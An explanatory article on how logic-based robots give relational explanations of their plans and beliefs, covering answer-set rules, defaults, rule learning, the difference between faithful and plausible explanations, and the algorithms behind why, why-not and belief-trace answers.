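# Relational explanations of robot decisions and beliefs, compared with feature attribution

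## What it means for a robot to explain its decisions and beliefs

Explainable robotics is the study of how robots can give people reasons for their actions and beliefs. *Integrated Knowledge-based Reasoning and Data-driven Learning for Explainable Agency in Robotics* (Sridharan, 2023) describes a two-armed robot at a table that holds coloured blocks, a yellow ball and a toy pig. The robot's goal is to have the ball on the orange block. The blue block is already there, so the robot plans to move it to the table first. When a person asks, "why do you want to pick up the blue block first?", the robot answers that the ball has to go on the orange block, which has the blue block on top of it. After the robot has finished, the person asks, "why did you not pick up the pig?", and the robot answers that the pig is not related to the goal.

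Both answers are relational explanations because they name objects, their properties, the relations between them, and the actions or rules that connect them. The answer about the blue block links one action to a later one through a relation between two blocks. The answer about the pig explains less. The robot could have picked up the pig, but that would have added steps without bringing the ball any closer to the orange block.

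In this field, a plan is a sequence of actions, one per time step, that the robot computes to reach a goal. A decision is the choice to include or omit an action at a given step of the plan. A belief is a statement that the robot's program treats as true at a given step, either because it came from the cameras or because the program derived it from other beliefs using a rule. The term does not imply consciousness. A learned model, such as a neural network, is a function fitted to data, and its parameters have no stated meaning. Feature attribution scores each input of a learned model for its contribution to one output. For a camera image, it marks the regions that contributed most and does not need names for the things in them.

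### Two families of explanation

Sridharan divides research on explainable AI into two broad groups. Methods in the first group take an existing system and try to make its outputs intelligible, for instance by tracing a decision back to the input data or by training a simpler model to imitate a complicated one. This group includes feature attribution, but also methods that push a planner towards plans people find easier to follow, so the two groups do not correspond exactly to neural networks and logic. Methods in the second group, which includes relational explanation, describe a reasoning system's decisions in terms the system already uses.

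The tabletop robot can answer questions in terms it already used to make its plan, such as "on", "orange block" and "pick up", which all occur in its program. Someone interpreting a trained neural network from outside has no such vocabulary and must work out what the network responded to from its behaviour or internals.

A single robot can need both relational explanations and feature attribution. The tabletop robot gets its facts from image-processing software, and only facts reported with high enough probability are added to its program as statements. Neural networks estimate whether a stack of objects is stable when the robot's rules cannot determine it. If asked why it believed that the red block was below the blue one at the start, the robot answers that it observed this at step 0, and its relational explanation ends there. Explaining how the software got from pixels to "below" is a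 task for feature attribution.

### Explainable agency

Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, coined the term "explainable agency" for an autonomous system's general ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning behind them. They had in mind systems that receive instructions, carry them out over a long period with little contact, and then explain what they did, such as a military robot that is debriefed after a mission. They consider this much harder than explaining one recommendation at a time, and they ask that such systems have four abilities.

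- **Justifying choices against alternatives.** The robot should state which options it considered while planning, what it expected of each, and why it preferred the one it took.
- **Reporting actions at a suitable level.** One of Sridharan's robots fetches a cup from the kitchen. Asked for a detailed account, it reports the grid cell it moved to and that it took the large cup by its handle, where a coarser report would mention only the kitchen and the cup.
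- **Saying how events departed from the plan.** The same robot at one point failed to lift a cup, observed that the cup was heavy and its own arm light, and added a rule against such lifts. An explainable agent should be able to recount an episode like this, say how it adapted, and discuss what it would have done had things gone otherwise.
- **Speaking in terms of beliefs and goals.** The robot may store its knowledge in any form, so long as it presents that knowledge through concepts people find familiar.

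All of this requires a memory. Langley and colleagues want the agent to record the states, actions and values it considered during planning, along with the reasons for its selections, so that it can retrieve them later. In 2017 they knew of no system with all four abilities. Sridharan presents the tabletop robot as an implementation of explainable agency. The description mostly fits, but the robot only partly justifies its choices against alternatives. When a person asks why it did not take an action, it looks for a rule that made the action impossible, rather than consulting a record of options it considered and rejected.

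Expert systems, which gave specialist advice by chaining if-then rules, already had explanation facilities in the 1970s. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the team behind MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on infections, recounts how these facilities began as a debugging aid. A command called RULE printed the rule under consideration in the programming language LISP. The team had the program translate its rules into English, and then replaced RULE with two commands, WHY and HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a sample dialogue in which a physician types WHY repeatedly to move up from MYCIN's question to the goal it serves. HOW leads back down to the evidence, in one case with the reply "You said so".

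Replaying the rules a system used turned out not to explain its decisions fully. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, give the example of a rule that recommends two antibiotics together. MYCIN could cite the rule accurately, but the rule left out that the drugs reinforce each other, so a novice learned what to prescribe but not why. Paris, in *Explainable Expert Systems*, attributed such gaps to system builders not recording the reasoning that had produced the rules. The tabletop robot has the same limit. It can cite the rule that it cannot pick up a block with another on top, but it cannot explain why the rule holds unless someone has also encoded the reason.

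### The questions people ask

Sridharan's robot handles five kinds of question. The examples below come from the tabletop, under various goals.

| Kind of question | Example | Substance of the robot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the plan | What was the plan? | The actions in order, beginning with picking up the blue block |
| Why action X? | Why pick up the blue block first? | The ball has to go on the orange block, and the blue block is there |
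| Why not action X? | Why not put the blue block on the tennis ball? | The tennis ball has an irregular surface |
| Why believe Y? | Why believe that the red block was below the blue one? | The robot observed it there at step 0 |
| What if? | What would happen if the ball is rolled? | The structure of blocks would be unstable |

The why and why-not questions come from explainable planning, a field that Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) set out through six questions in *Explainable Planning*. The other four are why the planner's proposal is better than the questioner's own, why the system cannot do something, why it needs to replan, and why it does not need to. Sridharan also credits them with plan description, but it is not one of the six. Fox and colleagues distinguish helping someone make sense of a plan from explaining why the planner made its decisions. A list of actions tells the listener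 what the robot did, but someone puzzled by the blue block may be just as puzzled after hearing it. Sridharan added the question about beliefs to the planning questions, while what-if questions are included to meet the demand of Langley and colleagues that an agent discuss situations that did not arise.

Fox and colleagues also say that an explanation should give the listener knowledge that they lack and believe the system has. "Because it got me closer to the goal" fails because the listener already knew that. For the blue block, that knowledge might be that it was on the orange one, which is easy to miss from the wrong side of the table. In a long plan, the listener may not see which later action the puzzling one prepares for. In a short plan, Fox and colleagues think "why did you do that?" is much more likely to mean "why didn't you do what I would have done?"

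Why-not questions can concern an action that was impossible or one that was unnecessary. The tennis ball is an example of the first, since a property of the ball ruled the action out. Decades earlier, MYCIN's designers had the program explain why it failed to make a decision by reporting what prevented the relevant rules from applying. The pig is an example of the second, where the answer requires a comparison. Fox and colleagues would have the system show that a plan containing the proposed action has a flaw or, failing that, is no better than the plan it chose.

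### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the robot had answered the question about the pig by saying that the pig is fragile. Many people would accept that answer, but if the robot's program contained nothing about fragility, the answer would be made up. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the reasoning that produced the decision. The paper is about language-processing systems, but a robot's explanation can also have either quality without the other.

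The best evidence that explanations can be plausible without being faithful comes from self-driving cars. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, studied neural networks that write out their reasons before they steer. They compared one driving model on 200 samples before and after further training that rewarded good driving, and had an annotator judge whether the written reasons fitted the scene. The further training often improved the predicted path even where the reasons had stayed the same or got worse. They conclude that explanations can look plausible and still be only loosely connected to what the car does. They fairly call the link they measured weak and inconclusive, since this sort of comparison raises suspicion about the written reasons without showing that any particular one is false. An intervention is a stronger test.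 If a car changes lane and gives a fallen tree as its reason, it should drive straight on when the tree is edited out of the image.

A robot's explanation can also be true but unconvincing. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) surveyed 33 people about a kitchen robot that does unexpected things. For example, when told to move cups from the table to the dishwasher, it ignores the cups and goes to open the dishwasher. According to the questionnaire, it cannot open the dishwasher while holding things. Respondents rated the usefulness of several possible explanations from 1 to 5. Explanations that gave only the robot's high-level goal averaged 1.59 and those that gave only the action averaged 1.53, while those that gave the circumstances behind the action averaged 4.38. The explanations that cited the robot's actual goal were true, but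 respondents found them of little use. The example is imperfect, since usefulness is not quite the same as being convincing and the researchers wrote the explanations for an imaginary robot.

The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness makes explanations harder to test. Langley and colleagues want evaluation to centre on human judgement, including ratings of clarity and trust. Jacovi and Goldberg argue, in effect, that such ratings measure plausibility, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the system and would not need the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds the ethical objection that people ask for an explanation to understand how the system decided, and a system built to persuade them that it decided well serves a different purpose. Langley and colleagues also propose measuring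 whether people can predict what the agent will do next. This is a better test of faithfulness, since an explanation that misdescribes the robot's reasons should eventually lead to wrong predictions.

The problem is severe for neural networks. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies for faithfulness that rest on different assumptions. The problem is less severe for a robot that reasons with explicit rules, because people can inspect the facts and rules behind its plan. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) relies on the same advantage for robots controlled by behaviour trees, which are branching programs that select the next action. Its method builds each explanation from the structure of the tree, whereas rival methods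 use a language model to write one.

Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other, so even these robots would have to be tested. They also prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is rather than whether it is faithful. The tabletop robot shows why faithfulness is better treated as a matter of degree. When several chains of rules support the same belief, the robot reports one of the shortest, so the listener hears a true but incomplete account of the support. Its answers also leave out the search that found the plan. Many planners choose actions by estimating the remaining distance to the goal, and Fox and colleagues consider that estimate unsuitable for explaining anything to a person. A relational explanation can be faithful to the knowledge that makes an action necessary or impossible, regardless of the order in which the program tried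 things.

Sridharan compares the content of the robot's answers with the answers the designer expected, and leaves studies with human subjects for later. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against using people's expected answers as a standard, because these tend to reflect what the system should have done. This objection is weaker when the designer can read the rules, but it still applies. A faithful answer can also be false. If the camera software had mistaken a shadow for the blue block, the robot would still have cited a blue block on the orange one, and it would have been reporting its reasons accurately.

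## How a robot's knowledge is written as relations and rules, and how rules are learned

The tabletop robot's program contains a description of its world and a record of what has happened there. The description starts with a vocabulary, in which the designer lists the types of thing that exist (such as objects, robots, sizes and surfaces), the attributes and relations they can have, and the actions the robot can take. The designer can arrange the types in a hierarchy, so that an apple is a kind of food and food is a kind of object. A block's size never changes, but the robot's actions can change whether it is on another block. A literal is a single statement in this vocabulary or its negation, such as `on(blue_block, orange_block)` or `¬on(pig, table)`, where `¬` means "not".

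Rules use variables, written as capital letters, which stand for any object of the right type. On a table with seven objects, the rule that the robot cannot pick up A if A is below B covers all 42 ordered pairs, and it still applies if someone adds an eighth object. A system whose inputs were a fixed list of yes-or-no entries, such as "orange below blue" and "orange below red", would need a separate rule for each pair. To apply the general rule, the robot replaces the variables with names from the scene, and the listener hears those names in its answer.

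### Three kinds of rule

Designers write the rules in an action language, a restricted notation for describing how actions change a world. It allows three kinds of statement, illustrated below with tabletop examples in slightly simplified notation.

| Kind of rule | In symbols | In English |
|---|---|---|
| What an action causes | `putdown(robot, A, B) causes on(A, B)` | If the robot puts A down on B, A is then on B |
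| What follows from what | `above(A, B) if below(B, A)` | If B is below A, then A is above B |
| When an action is impossible | `impossible pickup(robot, A) if below(A, B)` | The robot cannot pick up A while A is below B |

These are a causal rule, a state rule and a blocking rule. Each can have any number of conditions after "if". *Towards a Theory of Intentions for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Gomez, Sridharan and Riley, 2019) defines them by their effect on states. If the robot takes a causal rule's action in a state that meets the rule's conditions, the rule's literal is true in the next state. A state rule makes its literal true in any state that meets its conditions. A blocking rule makes its action impossible in any state that meets its conditions.

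State rules save a great deal of writing. The office robot that Gomez and colleagues describe has a causal rule for moving itself to a place, and a state rule that anything in its hand is wherever the robot is. Together, these rules imply that a book in the robot's hand moves with it from the office to the library, so no rule about moving books is needed. Another state rule is that nothing can be in two places at once, so once the book is in the library, it is no longer in the office. Anything that no rule changes stays as it was, an assumption known as inertia.

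A script then translates the statements into a logic program with numbered time steps. The causal and blocking rules from the table become:

```
holds(on(A, B), I+1) ← occurs(putdown(robot, A, B), I)
¬occurs(pickup(robot, A), I) ← holds(below(A, B), I)
```

The arrow means "if". The part before it is the rule's head, and the part after it is the body. The program also includes a history of what the robot observed and did at each step.

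### True, false and unknown

The program is written in a version of Answer Set Prolog, a logic language designed for incomplete knowledge. Software called a solver searches for answer sets, which are consistent sets of literals that the rules and the history support. The robot takes an answer set as its beliefs, and it believes only what the program requires.

Planning works in the same way. The designer adds the goal and lets the solver choose actions, and the answer set then contains the plan and the states it should produce. *Collaborate and explain on-the-fly* (Dodampegama and Sridharan, 2026) gives an example from a simulated household where a software agent helps make breakfast. In the answer set, the agent moves to the fridge at step 0, opens it at step 1, takes the milk at step 2 and is holding it at step 3. The answer set therefore lists both the actions and the facts that made them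 possible, and both can be used to explain the plan.

A literal is true if the answer set contains it, false if the answer set contains its negation, and unknown if the answer set contains neither. The language therefore has two kinds of negation. `¬p` means that the robot believes p is false, while `not p` means only that it does not believe p is true.

The difference can decide what a robot does. Suppose that a robot picks up a book in the library to take it to the office, but the sensor in its gripper is unreliable and it cannot tell whether it has the book. The designer could write the blocking rule for putting things down in either of these ways:

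```
¬occurs(putdown(robot, A, P), I) ← ¬holds(in_hand(robot, A), I)
¬occurs(putdown(robot, A, P), I) ← not holds(in_hand(robot, A), I)
```

With `¬` in the body, the rule does not stop the robot, because the robot does not believe that its hand is empty. With `not`, the robot must first find out whether its hand is empty, perhaps by looking. The choice also affects how the robot can explain itself. If someone asks why it did not put the book down, it can truthfully answer "I did not know whether I was holding it", but "I was not holding it" would be false.

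### Defaults and how they give way

Much everyday knowledge has exceptions. On the tabletop, a large object on top of a small one is usually unstable, which a designer can write as a default:

```
¬stable(A) if above(A, B), size(A, large), size(B, small), not stable(A)
```

The last condition makes this a default. The robot concludes that A is unstable unless it believes that A is stable. If it later comes to believe that A is stable, it withdraws the conclusion.

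Defaults about where things are at the start help a robot search. One such default is that books are usually in the library, with an exception for cookbooks, which are in the kitchen. Designers can also rank defaults. In *REBA* (Sridharan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), the robot expects textbooks to be in the main library or, failing that, in an auxiliary library. When it is sent to fetch a robotics textbook and fails to find it in the main library, it concludes that the book was never there and makes a new plan to try the auxiliary library.

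To allow for such surprises, each default comes with a consistency-restoring rule. For books in the library it is:

```
¬loc(X, library) +← book(X)
```

The plus sign means that the solver may assume some book is not in the library, but only if the program would otherwise have no answer set.

In *Towards a Theory of Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sridharan and Meadows give a short example in which a person asks a robot why it believes that an encyclopedia is in the study, and the robot answers.

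1. At step 0 the robot has not seen the encyclopedia, so the default places it in the library.
2. The history contains no action that moves it, so by inertia it is still in the library at step 4.
3. At step 4 the robot sees it in the study. Nothing can be in two places at once, and the program rejects any answer set that conflicts with an observation, so no answer set remains.
4. The solver turns to the consistency-restoring rule and treats the encyclopedia as an exception to the default. If the program has a second-choice default for books, such as the office, that has to give way too.
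5. The remaining consistent account has the encyclopedia in the study from step 0 onwards.

The robot replies that it had assumed the encyclopedia was in the library, then observed it in the study, and inferred that it had been in the study all along. This answer is good because the listener can distinguish what the robot assumed, observed and inferred. The inference could still be wrong, because somebody might have carried the encyclopedia to the study at step 2. The household agent of Dodampegama and Sridharan considers both possibilities when a book is missing from its usual place. A robot's explanation of a surprise therefore depends partly on which causes its designer thought to include.

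In the encyclopedia example, a new observation removed an old conclusion. Reasoning that allows this is called non-monotonic. In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, and any statement follows from a contradiction. A robot using classical logic that had recorded "the encyclopedia is in the library" as a plain fact could not retract it within the logic. Sridharan and colleagues warn that a wrong commitment in such a system can lead to failures the robot cannot recover from.

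A goal can also override a default. In one trial, the tabletop robot had a default that stacks with a small base are unstable, which kept it from putting things on the small blue block. When a person told it to put the tennis ball there, it found no plan that respected the default, so it assumed an exception and went ahead, even though it had no evidence that the ball would stay in place.

### From camera images to literals

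The robot's image-processing software finds the objects in a picture, estimates attributes such as size and surface, and labels the spatial relation between each pair. It has seven words for position (in, above, below, in front, behind, left and right) and three for distance (touching, not touching and far). The robot learns what these words mean from images that people have labelled. It stores each meaning as a histogram, which records how the measurements for that word were distributed across the examples. For each pair of objects in a new image, it computes histograms and chooses labels based on their similarity to the stored ones. It can revise the stored histograms when people give it feedback.

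These labels come with probabilities, but the logic program represents statements only as true, false or unknown. The tabletop robot therefore uses a threshold. If the software gives an observation a probability of about 0.9 or more, the observation enters the program as a literal, and the program treats it as certain. A less probable observation is left out, so its truth stays unknown unless a rule or a default settles it. The threshold does not have to be 0.9, and the value suggested for a related robot waiter is 0.85.

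Sridharan and colleagues illustrate the handover with an imaginary conversation between a logician, who reasons about rooms with rules and defaults, and a statistician, who reasons about grid cells with probabilities. The logician asks the statistician to look for a book in the library. The statistician searches and does not find it. There is a small chance that the statistician missed the book, but the statistician is confident enough to report that it is not in the library. The logician then plans the next search without being told about that doubt.

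This step discards the degree of confidence. A relation that the software rated at 0.91 and one that it rated at 0.999 become equally certain, and the robot reports both with the same "I observed it". An answer that depends on several uncertain observations is also more likely to contain an error. If three independent observations each have a 0.9 probability of being correct, the chance that all three are correct is about 73%. For ten observations it is about 35%. In the tests on the physical robot, recognition of spatial relations had an error rate of about 15%.

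Mota and Sridharan (2020), in *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics*, point out that non-monotonic reasoning lets the robot recover from errors caused by too low a threshold. This works only when something later contradicts the error, as seeing the encyclopedia contradicted the default. Otherwise, the false literal stays in the program and can appear in any explanation that depends on it.

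A robot could avoid some of this loss by keeping and reporting the probabilities. Sridharan and Meadows describe a simulated baking robot that, when asked how likely the yellow bowl is to contain cocoa, answers that it is 95% sure there is none. The tabletop robot could in principle attach such figures to the observations in its answers, as in "I observed it, with 91% confidence", so that a listener would know which observation to check first if the answer seemed wrong.

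### Who writes the rules?

Critics of logic-based robots often object that they need comprehensive domain knowledge in advance. Dodampegama and Sridharan reply that their agent can work with incomplete knowledge and improve it over time, that software can automate most of the encoding, and that writing down what people already know takes much less effort than training a purely data-driven system. Their experiments measure steps, time and accuracy but not the hours people spend writing down knowledge, so the comparison of effort is a judgement.

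The size of their program gives the reply some support. The complete version for the simulated household has seven actions, nine causal rules and 26 blocking rules, plus state rules. With one agent and one human, the household can be in about 10^25 states. A few dozen rules can cover so many states because each rule applies to every object of the right type.

However, the designers chose these objects and actions themselves, and a robot in a real kitchen would soon encounter things that nobody had written rules for. Missing rules lead to bad plans and leave gaps in the robot's answers, which is why the same researchers have put so much work into having robots learn rules.

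### Learning rules from failed predictions

The tabletop robot takes a failed prediction as a sign that its rules are incomplete. If it expects a literal to be true after an action but does not observe it, a blocking rule may be missing, because the action may have been impossible. If it observes an unexpected change, a causal rule may be missing.

Suppose the robot does not know that it cannot pick up a covered block. It tries to pick up the orange block from under the blue one and expects to be holding it afterwards, but finds that it is not. It then does the following.

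1. It simulates the same action from a range of starting states and records whether each outcome matches its expectations.
2. From each starting state it keeps the literals that mention an object involved in the action, and replaces the names with variables. "The orange block is below the blue block" becomes "A is below B".
3. It builds a decision tree, which sorts the samples through a series of yes-or-no questions about these literals. At each branch it chooses the unused literal that best separates the matches from the mismatches.
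4. It turns a branch into a candidate rule if at least 95% of the samples at the end of the branch had the same outcome (the purity threshold) and the branch accounts for at least 5% of the labelled examples (the support threshold).
5. It checks the candidates on examples it has not used before, and discards any with less than 5% support there.

In this case, the tree includes a test for whether A is below another object, and the "yes" branch gives the missing blocking rule.

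The robot learns rules about stability in much the same way, but from labelled images of stacks. Learning starts when its existing rules give no answer or a wrong one. Sridharan reports that the robot learned that an object placed on another with an irregular surface is unstable. The designers can lower the thresholds considerably so that the robot can learn defaults, which have exceptions.

Decision trees built from a few noisy examples can produce spurious rules, so the robot filters them further. It repeats the procedure on different subsets of the data and keeps only the rules that recur. It also merges near-duplicates. For example, it might learn both of these:

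```
¬stable(A) ← above(A, B), surface(B, irregular)
¬stable(A) ← above(A, B), surface(B, irregular), size(B, large)
```

The size of the lower object doesn't matter here, because an irregular surface is enough to make the stack unstable. The robot groups rules that have the same head and share at least one condition, then tries combinations of one rule from each group. It keeps the combination that classifies ten labelled scenes most accurately.

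Finally, each rule has a strength that decays exponentially unless the robot uses the rule or learns it again, and the robot deletes rules that become too weak. This removes rules that no longer apply, but it can also remove correct rules that are seldom needed. For example, the robot could delete a correct rule about the pig because nobody had asked it to move the pig for a while.

The procedure also assumes that the robot's hardware rarely fails, and treats such failures as exceptions that should not trigger learning. This is a strong assumption for a robot whose manipulation error rate was about 15% in the physical tests. If the gripper slips, the robot observes that it is not holding the object, which is also what it observes when a blocking rule is missing. The purity threshold and the repeated runs should filter out many of these accidents, but not if the gripper always slips on the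 same kind of object.

### How well the robot recovers missing rules

To test the procedure, the robot's developers removed five rules from its program and ran the learning algorithm 20 times. Three of the rules stated that the robot cannot pick up a block that is below another, cannot pick up a block while holding something else, and cannot put down a block it is not holding. The other two stated that picking up a block puts it in the hand and that putting it down takes it out.

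The developers measured precision (the share of learned rules that were correct) and recall (the share of missing rules that the robot recovered).

| Scoring | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: any difference from the original rule is an error | 69.2% | 78.3% |
| Relaxed: superfluous conditions are forgiven | 96% | 95.1% |

The gap between the rows means that most of the errors were rules with an unnecessary condition. In one case, the robot learned that after putting down a block it is no longer holding that block, provided that it is not holding another object. The extra condition does not harm planning for a robot that holds one object at a time, but it can make an explanation worse because the robot might cite it as part of its reason. The relaxed scores are therefore a fair measure of whether the robot learned enough to act, while the strict scores better indicate how free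 its explanations will be of irrelevant conditions.

The learned rules greatly improved the robot's plans. The developers gave it 200 planning problems based on real scenes, each with and without the rules it had learned. The rules raised the share of optimal plans from 40% to 90% and reduced the share that failed to reach the goal from 49% to zero. In simulated scenes, which had more objects, failures fell from 40% to zero, but only 30% of the plans were optimal even with the learned rules. Because the comparison was with a robot that lacked the rules altogether, it shows that the rules helped, but not whether learned rules are as good as ones a designer would write.

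The task was also easier in one respect than learning about a new environment, because the robot already had the words "below" and "in hand" and only had to find the right combination of them. If a block had been too heavy to lift and the vocabulary had contained nothing about weight, no decision tree over the existing literals could have produced the correct rule.

### Learning rules from what people say

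People can give a robot new words as well as new rules. An earlier robot described by Sridharan and Meadows learned from spoken descriptions of what other robots were doing. When it was told that "the robot is labeling a big textbook" and observed that the book then had a label, it added labelling to its list of actions, along with a rule that labelling a book causes it to be labelled. The method assumed that the other robots had the same abilities as the learner, that people described one action at a time, and that their descriptions might be ambiguous but not deliberately misleading.

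Dodampegama and Sridharan use a language model to turn remarks about other agents into candidate rules. Their agent works in the simulated household with teammates it has not met before, and it sometimes hears a remark about what another agent can or cannot do, for instance that Agent 1 cannot put a cake in the microwave because the door is shut. It passes the remark to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with two worked examples and the forms of the three kinds of rule. The agent discards any output in the wrong format.

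The agent then fits the candidate rule into its existing vocabulary. If the rule mentions an unfamiliar object, such as a cake, the agent uses the language model to identify the known types the object belongs to and files it under the most specific one. If the rule contains an unfamiliar verb, the agent looks up synonyms in WordNet, an electronic dictionary of related words, so that it does not add "pick" as a new action when it already has "grab". It replaces particular names with variables and adds the rule to its program if the rule is not already there.

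Afterwards, the agent tries out its newly learned actions in simulation and uses decision trees to find rules missing from the remarks. The method is similar to the tabletop robot's, with a purity threshold of 90% and a minimum of 2% of the data for each branch. In one example, the agent learned that it cannot switch on an appliance from a different location or while the appliance's door is open.

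To test this, Dodampegama and Sridharan gave an agent a program with roughly 40% to 45% of the knowledge missing and teamed it with a simulated human and a fully informed agent. They ran ten episodes of three runs each, and the agent kept what it had learned from one run to the next.

| | Missing at the start | Learned after one run | Learned after three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 14 | 4–5 | 8–9 |
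| Actions | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Causal rules | 3 | 1–2 | 2–3 |
| Blocking rules | 10 | 6–7 | 9–10 |

They also report a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 1.0 for causal rules, and 1.0 on both measures for blocking rules. The perfect recall is hard to reconcile with the counts in the table, unless it covers only the rules that the agent had a chance to learn. The counts better show how quickly the agent filled the gaps in its knowledge. In a separate set of 20 trials, the team needed 24% fewer steps and 16% less time when the agent had the learned knowledge. Without it, the agent often could not find a valid plan, and its teammates had to do its share of the work.

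The main weakness of the test is that a script generated all the remarks. It used the template "Agent A can or cannot do X to Y because Z" and took the reason from the conditions in the complete rules. The language model was therefore turning sentences generated from rules back into rules, which is much easier than interpreting what people say in kitchens. A person might say "not like that, it's still open", leaving the agent to work out what was open and which action was wrong, or might give a mistaken reason. Once the agent has accepted a mistaken rule, it plans with that rule and can accurately cite it as the reason it did not use the microwave.

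## How the robot finds its answer to a why question

When someone asks the tabletop robot a question, its program already contains everything it can use to answer: the rules, the history, and the answer set that holds its plan and beliefs. The robot has to find the few literals relevant to the question and put them into a sentence.

In the system Sridharan describes, software turns speech into text, labels each word's part of speech, and uses WordNet to match synonyms to the robot's own vocabulary. The robot then works out whether the person has given it a goal, which it sends to the planner, or asked a question. To answer a question, a component called the program analyzer searches the rules and the answer set for relevant literals and inserts them into a ready-made sentence template. If the person mentions "the yellow object" and there are several, the robot asks which one they mean. If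 the person does not mention a time step, the robot looks for the step of its plan that fits the question.

The templates are fixed, so the content of an answer depends on which literals the robot selects. The robot uses a different selection procedure for each kind of question.

### Describing the plan

To describe its plan, the robot retrieves every literal of the form `occurs(action, step)` from the answer set and puts them in order. In one trial, its goal was to have the red block on the orange one. Afterwards it reported that it had picked up the blue block and put it on the table, done the same with the orange block, and then picked up the red block and put it on the orange one. The description doesn't include reasons because the robot consults no rules to produce it.

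### Why did you do that?

Suppose the blue block is on the orange block and the goal is to have the orange block on the table. The robot's plan begins with picking up the blue block at step 0, putting it on the table at step 1 and picking up the orange block at step 2.

Suppose a person asks, "Why did you pick up the blue block at step 0?" The robot looks for something that would have prevented a later action if picking up the blue block hadn't removed it.

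1. It lists the actions after step 0. One of them is picking up the orange block at step 2.
2. It finds the blocking rules for those actions. One rule is that the robot cannot pick up A while A is below B.
3. It replaces the variables with names from the scene, which gives `below(orange_block, blue_block)`.
4. It checks whether this literal was true at step 0 and had stopped being true by step 1. It had, because by then the blue block was in the robot's hand.
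5. It pairs the literal with the later action and answers that it had to pick up the orange block, which was below the blue block.

The comparison in step 4 identifies what the action changed. Many facts were true at step 0, such as the colour of the pig, but the robot cites only a fact that blocked its plan and then became false. It can use the same procedure for a plan it has not yet carried out, because the answer set contains the states the robot expects as well as the actions.

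The procedure also works for the next action. Suppose someone asks why the robot put the blue block down at step 1. The relevant rule is that the robot cannot pick up a block while holding something else. It was holding the blue block at step 1 but not at step 2, so the answer is that it had to pick up the orange block and its hand was full. This explains why the robot put the blue block down, but not why it chose the table.

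A similar gap appears in one of Sridharan's simulated scenes, where the robot has to move a yellow cylinder onto a green cube. A green mug and a red cube are above the cylinder, and a yellow cube is on the green cube. When a person asks why it wants to pick up the mug, the robot answers that it has to place the cylinder on the green cube and that the cylinder is below the mug. Picking up the mug doesn't free the cylinder, because the red cube is still in the way. The robot cites the mug anyway because it checks one literal at a time, and `below(cylinder, mug)` is no longer true after the mug is picked up. Sridharan notes that the robot could equally well have moved the yellow cube first. The answer explains why the mug has to move at some point, but not why the robot moves it first.

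The procedure can also find more reasons than the robot reports. In the example with the blue block, the robot later puts that block on the table, and it has a rule that it cannot put down a block it is not holding. It was not holding the blue block at step 0, but it was at step 1. Under the procedure, "I had to put the blue block on the table, and I was not holding it" is therefore another reason for picking it up, which is true but unhelpful. Sridharan's algorithm returns every such pair of a literal and a later action, but the sample answers give only one, and the description has no rule for choosing between them.

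A more serious problem arises when an action in the middle of a plan achieves part of the goal. Suppose the robot has to put the red block on the orange one and the pig on the blue one, and it starts with the red block. If someone asks why it put the red block on the orange one, the procedure searches the later actions and finds that the robot had to pick up the pig, which it couldn't do while holding the red block. The answer would be that the robot needed a free hand for the pig. This leaves out the main reason, that the goal required the red block to be there, because the procedure never checks the goal. For the last action of a plan, it finds no reason at all because there are no later actions.

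### Why didn't you do something else?

To explain why it did not take an action, the robot looks for a rule that excluded the action. In the same plan, the robot put the blue block on the table at step 1. A person asks why it did not use the tennis ball instead.

1. The robot looks for blocking rules whose head matches the action in the question, and finds this one:

```
¬occurs(putdown(robot, A, B), I) ← surface(B, irregular)
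```

2. It replaces A with the blue block and B with the tennis ball. The body of the rule becomes `surface(tennis_ball, irregular)`.
3. It checks whether the answer set contains this literal, and it does.
4. It answers that the tennis ball has an irregular surface.

Sridharan's pseudo-code adds the condition that the literal must have stopped being true by the next step, as in the procedure for actions the robot did take. The accompanying text omits this condition, and the example works only without it, because a tennis ball's surface does not change. The condition makes sense when the robot is looking for what its own action changed, but not when the question is about an action it didn't take.

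The robot can use the same procedure to justify refusing a request. In a simulated scene, a person told it to put a pitcher on a rubber duck. It refused because it had learned that objects on irregular surfaces are unstable. When asked why, it answered that the duck has an irregular surface.

These answers give the facts that satisfied a rule but leave out the rule. A listener who hears that the duck has an irregular surface has to infer that the robot avoids putting things on such surfaces. That inference is easy, but others can be harder. In another trial, a person asked why the robot had not put the orange block on the blue one, and it answered, "Because the blue cube is small." The robot was applying the default that a large object on a small one is usually unstable. It mentioned neither this default nor the size of the orange block, so a listener could conclude that it never puts anything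 on small blocks.

If no blocking rule applies, the action was possible, so the robot needs another kind of answer, as with the pig that had nothing to do with the goal.

### Tracing a belief back to an observation

The answer about the tennis ball ends after one rule, but a person may want to know why the robot believed the fact it cited. The robot answers questions about beliefs by building a belief trace, a tree with the belief at its root. The robot can also start the tree from an action it did not take.

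1. It selects the rules whose head matches the root.
2. It fills in the variables in each rule's body and checks whether the answer set supports the resulting literals.
3. For each supported rule, it adds a branch that contains the rule and those literals.
4. It treats each of those literals as a new target and repeats the procedure until no further rule applies.

Suppose that a green cylinder is on a white cube at the start, and a person asks why the robot did not pick up the white cube at step 0. The trace looks like this:

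```
The robot did not pick up the white cube at step 0
├── impossible while holding something else: no support
└── impossible while the cube is below something:
    below(white_cube, green_cylinder)
    └── because above(green_cylinder, white_cube)
        └── because on(green_cylinder, white_cube)
            └── observed at step 0
```

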